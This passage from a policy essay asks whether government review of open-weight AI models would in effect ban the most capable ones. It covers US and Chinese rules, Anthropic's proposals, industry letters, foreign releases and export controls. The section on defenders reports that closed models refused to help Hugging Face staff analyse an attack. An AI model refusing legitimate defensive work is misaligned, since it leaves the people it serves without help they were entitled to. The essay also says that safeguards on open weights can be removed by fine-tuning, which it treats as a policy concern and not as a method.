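- Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed, or be opened only to a limited extent.

The middle level could become an approval regime for open weights if developers had to pass the assessment before publishing. The top level would explicitly ban some releases.

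Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Model B would not meet the first criterion, but the second, read literally, might cover most models that are good at programming.

China's Commerce Ministry has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), but the limits are not law. Trivium China, a research firm, says the talks are about export controls on model weights. President Xi Jinping promised in July to encourage open source, but he also called for AI to be secure and controllable. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that the Chinese term for "open source" is vague enough that the government could stop open model releases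 without breaking the promise.

### The four test questions in both countries

The questions from the permit disputes produce few clear answers here, because neither government reviews the release of open weights.

| | United States, 2026 | China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can an open model pass? | No pass mark is known, and the August framework left open models out | The rules register services, not weights |
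| Does any open model pass? | None is known to have been submitted | Developers publish weights without registering them |
| How long does a decision take? | Up to 30 days for closed models | No wait for weights is known |
| Which class is shut out? | No open models; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline for a time | No open models |

The only models known to have been blocked were closed (bottom row), which is evidence against the prediction that reviews become bans. But given the top two rows, a critic can still argue that open models have avoided refusal only because nobody has reviewed them.

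Delay would be a minor problem if the United States extended its review to open models and kept to the 30 days. If Moonshot had submitted Kimi K3 on the day it announced the model, the review would have ended on 15 August, 19 days after the weights actually came out. That is a short wait for a model that was already more than four months behind the best closed models, but a six-month review would be much more harmful.

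## Whether refusing the most capable open models is the purpose

Defenders of approval regimes have a third reply, which concedes much of what the critics claim. Model C, the hypothetical frontier model, can help with a serious attack, and anyone who downloaded it could remove its safeguards within minutes. A reviewer who stops its developer from publishing the weights is doing what the regime is meant to do. Drug regulators ban drugs that fail their trials, and that is not an objection to drug regulation. Similarly, calling the policy a ban describes what happens to Model C but doesn't show that the policy is wrong.

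This defence covers only models like Model C. If the reviewer also refused Model B, which stays harmless even after hostile fine-tuning, defenders would have to change the rule or justify it some other way. They also need a threshold for danger that is set in advance and can be justified, because otherwise "dangerous" may come to mean whatever the reviewer refused.

### Aim, side effect or accident

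Suppose three legislators, Ruth, Omar and Helen, vote for the same approval rule, and no open-weight model as capable as Model C can be approved under it.

- Ruth doesn't want the public to have the weights of any model that capable. The ban is her aim.
- Omar wants to keep help with weapons and serious cyberattacks away from people who would use it. He knows that no open model like C can pass at present, and he accepts the ban as a side effect.
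- Helen was thinking of chatbots that companies run on their own servers. She never considered downloadable weights, so the ban is an unintended result.

The difference between Ruth and Omar would show if someone invented safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Omar would be glad to see Model C published with them, while Ruth would look for another reason to refuse it.

To be honest about the ban, Ruth should state it in the text of the law. If she instead writes a neutral-looking test that she expects all of the most capable open models to fail, her colleagues may vote for a ban they would have rejected had it been stated plainly. Developers might also spend hundreds of millions of dollars training models for an open release that she never meant to allow.

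Omar can leave the text neutral, because his actual concern is the risk. But he should tell people what he expects the rule to do, including roughly which models it will stop and for how long. If he says only that "this bill does not ban open models", he will mislead people about its effect, even though the text contains no ban.

Helen was not being dishonest when she voted. Altman and Marcus may have been in her position in 2023, when they proposed recalling or revoking models, apparently without considering copies that people had already downloaded. Once critics have explained the problem, Helen has to amend the rule or defend it. If she knowingly leaves the rule unchanged, she is in Omar's position and owes the public the same explanation he does.

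Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar openly calls it a ban, so his aim is clear, but people can still disagree about whether a ban is good policy.

### Four positions on refusing open models

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) expected refusals, because they thought some future models would be too risky to open, "at least initially". They thought open release had brought large net benefits for most software and AI so far, and that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the most dangerous level. The riskier models might become safe to publish once society was better prepared or safeguards had improved. Until then, developers could widen access in stages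 or let researchers and auditors use the models under supervision. Governments might need licences, fines or liability law to enforce these limits.

They wrote about "highly capable" models instead of "frontier" ones because a dangerous model stays dangerous after more capable ones appear. Their position is close to Omar's, since they objected to the danger and hoped the restrictions could end.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring AI models to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control to be allowed on the American market. The tests would be the same for open and closed models and for American and Chinese ones. Passing would bring the risk down to a manageable level without guaranteeing safety. Because this standard is much weaker than proof of safety, Model B could meet it.

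A rule about market access does not necessarily stop a developer from publishing a model. If Moonshot's next model failed the tests, Moonshot could still upload the weights in China, and the American rule would mainly stop law-abiding American businesses from using them. For an American developer, the rule might have the same effect as a ban on publication, because publishing the weights would put the model on the American market. The Just Security proposal would also have officials withdraw a model if later tests reveal a flaw, which would work much better for a model offered through an API than for weights that people have already copied.

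The main statement from the other side is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July. It followed reports that the Trump administration might act against open models, particularly Chinese ones. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* lists trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order among the options under discussion. More than 230 companies and organisations have signed the letter, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post by a supporter of open weights.

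The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and altered copies are hard to trace, but they don't think prohibition is the right response. They oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The word "premature" leaves room for later restrictions, but they don't indicate in the letter when restrictions would be justified. If only an actual attack counts as a demonstrated harm, the restriction on Model C would come after people had copied the weights. If a test result also counts, the signatories' position is much closer to that of people who want mandatory testing.

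Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which had not signed, answered the letter three days later in a statement on the company's website. He agreed that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He did not agree that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that giving everyone access helps defenders more than attackers. He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted export controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models.

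### Whether Anthropic's denial fits its proposals

Amodei wrote in July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". A month earlier, he had compared frontier models to airplanes and written that governments should block or reverse the release of any that don't meet high safety standards (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*).

Suppose Model C's developer asks to publish the weights. By Amodei's June standard, the government should refuse, and it should refuse every other open model like C. That would ban some open-weight models. But at the end of his July statement, Amodei denied only that Anthropic wanted to ban them "as a category". That denial is true, because Model B's developer could still publish. The two statements are consistent as long as "a ban on open-weights models" means a ban on all of them.

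Amodei was less clear about how much his rule would stop. He wrote that testing should decide whether open models pose more risk. Yet in the same statement he described guardrails and monitoring as very difficult to apply to open models, and noted that nobody can withdraw published weights. Tests are still needed to show whether a particular model has a dangerous capability. But if they show that it does, and that only safeguards prevent its use, it follows from his account of open weights that the developer shouldn't publish the model. He is therefore in Omar's position too, and a fuller statement would have warned that the rule might keep the best open models unpublished for years. He did call modular training, which lets a developer delete sensitive knowledge before release, a promising way to make open models safer, so he would presumably be happy to see a harmless version of Model C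 published.

Anthropic has since made two further proposals. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, based on a Politico report, describes a draft bill from October. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises five principles for legislation that Amodei set out in an essay on 30 November. The table applies all three proposals to Model C, with strong safeguards on the API version.

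| Anthropic's proposal | When the government could block a model | Could it block Model C's weights? | Could it block Model C's API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June framework | An assessment finds a significant catastrophic risk with safeguards counted | Yes | No |
| October draft bill | There is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Depends on "imminent" | Probably not |
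| November principles | Capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards | Yes | No |

How the October draft treats open models could depend heavily on the meaning of "imminent". According to CNA, only a federal judge could order the suspension, after a request from the Commerce Department. Someone who downloads Model C might need a year to make a pathogen with it. If "imminent" means an attack is about to happen, a judge could hardly stop the release, and the bill would be more lenient towards open models than the June framework. If it means the last chance to prevent the harm is about to pass, publication could meet the test.

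None of this requires proof that a model is safe. Amodei wrote in the November essay that we can never reduce risks to precisely zero but can make them very small (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A reviewer who held models to the "very small" standard could still approve Model B. Legislators may soon have to decide what "very small" means, since Democrats, whose leaders have called for an AI bill, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

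### What the companies stand to gain

Anthropic sells access to closed models. Amodei admitted that banning Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

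Many signatories of the letter also have money at stake. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that people use to run downloaded models, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, and start-ups save money by building on free weights. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, and signed after initially abstaining. They may have come to agree with the letter or wanted to avoid the criticism Anthropic was getting.

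These interests are a good reason to distrust claims that outsiders can't check, such as a company's account of its own unpublished tests. They aren't evidence of whether people can strip Model C's safeguards or how long it takes to make a vaccine. We can answer those questions with other evidence, whoever raised them. Both sides also have supporters with less to gain. Many of Seger's colleagues worked at universities and research institutes. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, defends open weights but calls it sensible for developers to take more care when releasing powerful models.

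Just Security raises the more specific suspicion that Anthropic would spare Western open models and use unproven accusations of distillation to ban Chinese ones. Amodei's statement doesn't go that far. He wanted to deter distillation, but he opposed a blanket ban on open models and didn't specify what the government should do to a company that had distilled a model. The suspicion is still a useful check on any future rule. If Model C and a Chinese model are equally dangerous and the government refuses only the Chinese one, the rule's purpose is probably not safety.

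### If other countries publish anyway

A ban on publishing Model C may do little to stop attackers if a foreign company publishes an equally capable model. Tony Peng, an AI reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* notes that since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories.

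How much a refusal achieves depends on when another developer publishes a comparable open model. Suppose an American company is ready to publish Model C in January, and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable open model in May. Refusing Model C keeps that capability from the public for four months. If the Chinese company had published the previous November, the refusal would achieve almost nothing, and customers who wanted an open model would use the Chinese one.

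Some countries already build on Chinese models, even when they are trying to develop their own. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and partly funded by the government, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares this to Huawei's strategy in telecoms, arguing that China gives the weights away, sells the products around them and benefits from the resulting dependence. If American reviewers refused many open models, they could push more countries towards Chinese ones.

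One reply is that a ban can be useful even if some people still download the model. If hosting platforms and cloud companies cut off a model that failed review, as MacCarthy proposes, ordinary people would find it hard to get and run. He accepts that the main gap is companies and data centres outside American jurisdiction. A capable attacker could use those, so his answer works best against casual misuse.

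Amodei would act earlier, by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He thinks Chinese companies can't build more powerful models than American ones without American chips. Keeping them further behind would also keep each American refusal effective for longer. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

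So far, though, the controls haven't kept Chinese companies far behind. Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models by only about four months. Amodei attributes this partly to smuggled chips and distillation, which better enforcement might reduce. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) expresses doubt that tighter restrictions can fully prevent valuable technology from spreading. Schiffer argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026) that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when people around the world are building on open models.

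The foreign-release objection is probably the strongest one against a ban by the United States alone. Refusing Model C may still provide a useful delay of a few months, but the benefit to the country would be much smaller relative to the drawbacks.

### Whether defenders lose more than attackers

The signatories of the July letter argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face's experience supports them, since its staff had to analyse an attack with an open Chinese model after closed American models refused. A ban on Model C's weights would stop law-abiding security teams from running the model on their own machines, while criminals might obtain a stolen copy or a foreign equivalent.

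This argument is weak for biological weapons, because publishing a model wouldn't help attackers and defenders equally. Amodei worries that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas defending a population takes years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid vaccines. A model might help design a vaccine faster, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give millions of injections.

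Software is a harder case, because defenders can use a model to find flaws and fix them. Suppose Model C can find 1,000 serious flaws in the programs that hospitals use. If its developer publishes the weights today, attackers and defenders start looking for the flaws at the same time. Suppose the developer instead gives security teams six months of private access first, and they fix 900 of the flaws. Attackers who get the weights later can then exploit the remaining 100, plus the fixed ones wherever hospitals haven't installed the updates.

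This example supports delaying publication only if defenders get access. Hugging Face couldn't get the help it needed from closed models, so a promise of API access isn't enough if the safeguards block defenders as if they were attackers. A reviewer who refuses Model C's weights could require its developer to give vetted defenders a version that answers their questions. Özcan and colleagues suggest that in future some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes, which would let security teams run the model themselves. But any of those users could leak the weights. Seger and colleagues point out that Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and someone leaked them a week later.

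The July letter also argues that openness helps defence by letting many researchers find flaws in the models themselves and develop better safeguards. Open-source software has often benefited from this. Seger and colleagues doubted that highly capable models would benefit as much, because finding their flaws takes a lot of time and resources, and the fixes are often complicated and hard to apply. Researchers may well learn more from open weights than from an API. For Model C, however, they could learn much of this from a harmless model trained in the same way, without the dangerous one being released to everyone.

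### Concentration of power

Even if the refusals worked as intended, no foreign company published an equivalent, and defenders got all the access they needed, the most capable models would be available only through the few companies that run them. The July letter warns that a failure at any one of those companies could then do widespread damage, that there would be less competition, and that everyone would depend on a handful of suppliers for an essential technology.

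Customers would notice the difference, because a business that runs an open model on its own computers has no conversations stored with an AI company, and nobody can switch its model off. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it, according to the Atlantic Council. OpenAI could hand them over because they were on its servers. Anthropic's customers had a model switched off in June.

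Restrictions could affect poorer countries more. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs. Most countries can't train a frontier model, but they can download one and adapt it. He argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative would make these countries more dependent on foreign providers and push some users into informal channels that nobody can oversee.

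One reply is that publishing weights doesn't necessarily spread power widely. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma write in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that open weights aren't the panacea for democratising AI that their advocates claim. Running a very large model takes expensive hardware, so cloud companies may gain much of the benefit. Seger and colleagues thought democratic oversight of AI companies could achieve some of what people want from openness. Governments could also require companies to offer their best models to everyone on fair terms.

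These measures might help, but a customer who relies on a regulator still has less control than one who has the weights. Approval regimes also give power to the reviewer. Axios observed after the June restrictions that the government had shown it could stop a frontier model, but nobody had settled who should decide or what evidence they would need. Requiring equal treatment and letting companies appeal to a court would limit abuses by officials, but wouldn't return any control to the people who can no longer download the best models.

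This is a real drawback of refusing Model C, and better tests can't remove it. A defender of the refusal has to argue that the benefits outweigh it. That seems plausible if Model C could help kill thousands of people and the refusal would keep it from those who would use it that way, but much less so if the model is only slightly better at common kinds of fraud. The drawback also grows as more of the economy comes to depend on models that only a few companies can run.

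### When a temporary refusal has no end date

Seger and colleagues wanted some models to stay closed only at first, but officials may find it hard to reverse a refusal. An official who lifts a refusal shortly before an attack can expect blame, while one who keeps a harmless model unpublished for an extra year probably won't be blamed, because few people know what they would have done with it. A refusal without an end date could therefore continue long after the reason for it has gone.

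A legislature can counter this by making refusals expire. For example, the refusal of Model C might lapse after twelve months unless the reviewer renewed it based on new evidence. Anthropic's framework includes a somewhat similar option, under which emergency measures would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. The framework also calls for a review, at least once a year, of which developers the rules cover. Neither provision sets an end date for an ordinary refusal.

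Expiry dates on refusals are more useful when the threat is cyberattacks than when it is biological weapons, because defences against disease take much longer to build. If the main danger is a pathogen and the country still has no suitable vaccine after a year, a conscientious reviewer would renew the refusal, perhaps many times. Omar shouldn't call such a rule temporary without also saying that it might last a decade.

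Foreign releases can make this worse, since the American refusal of Model C may stay in force long after a Chinese company has published an equally capable model. The rule could let the developer apply again as soon as that happens, but then releases from the least careful country would determine when developers elsewhere could publish.

### What delay and agreement could buy

Chatham House points out that stopping models just before release doesn't slow frontier development. Companies can keep training better models and using them privately. Delaying Model C's release gives people time to prepare for when anyone can download a similar model, but the delay does little good if nobody uses it to fix software or build up defences against disease.

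If the United States alone refused such models, the delay would probably last months. If China refused them too, it would last until someone else could train one, which depends on how quickly training gets cheaper. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3, the most powerful model of June 2020, cost at least $4.6 million, and that by September 2022, 27 months later, training an equally powerful model was theoretically possible for $450,000, about a tenth as much. If Model C cost $500 million and training costs fell at the same rate, an equally powerful model would cost $50 million after 27 months and $5 million after four and a half years. Many companies could afford that, and perhaps some criminal groups, although they would also need chips and skilled people. A joint refusal might therefore delay such models by a few years, which is long enough to start building defences against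 biological weapons and perhaps to finish some of them.

Amodei thinks testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He considers limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons possible because China would benefit too. MacCarthy notes that the American and Chinese governments already cooperate against child pornography networks and online scam centres, and he expects similar efforts on AI to work if they stay narrow and technical. He also thinks the United States would have more bargaining power if every model, including Chinese open ones, had to meet American safety rules to enter the US market.

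Neither government is likely to trust the other's tests. Just Security suggests a neutral international agency whose assessments all governments would accept, and Gomes wants a body similar in role to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. China may be reluctant, because open models bring it influence abroad, and in July 2026 it hosted the signing of a 29-country agreement to found a new AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai. But Homeland Security News Wire reports that China's standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release open models.

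An agreement not to publish certain weights would be easier to check than one about training or military use, since anyone can see whether a model is available to download. Agreeing beforehand which models are too dangerous would be the hard part, because testers from both countries would need access to unpublished weights that companies want to keep secret. A government could let someone leak a model and then call it theft, so the agreement would also have to cover how companies protect their weights.
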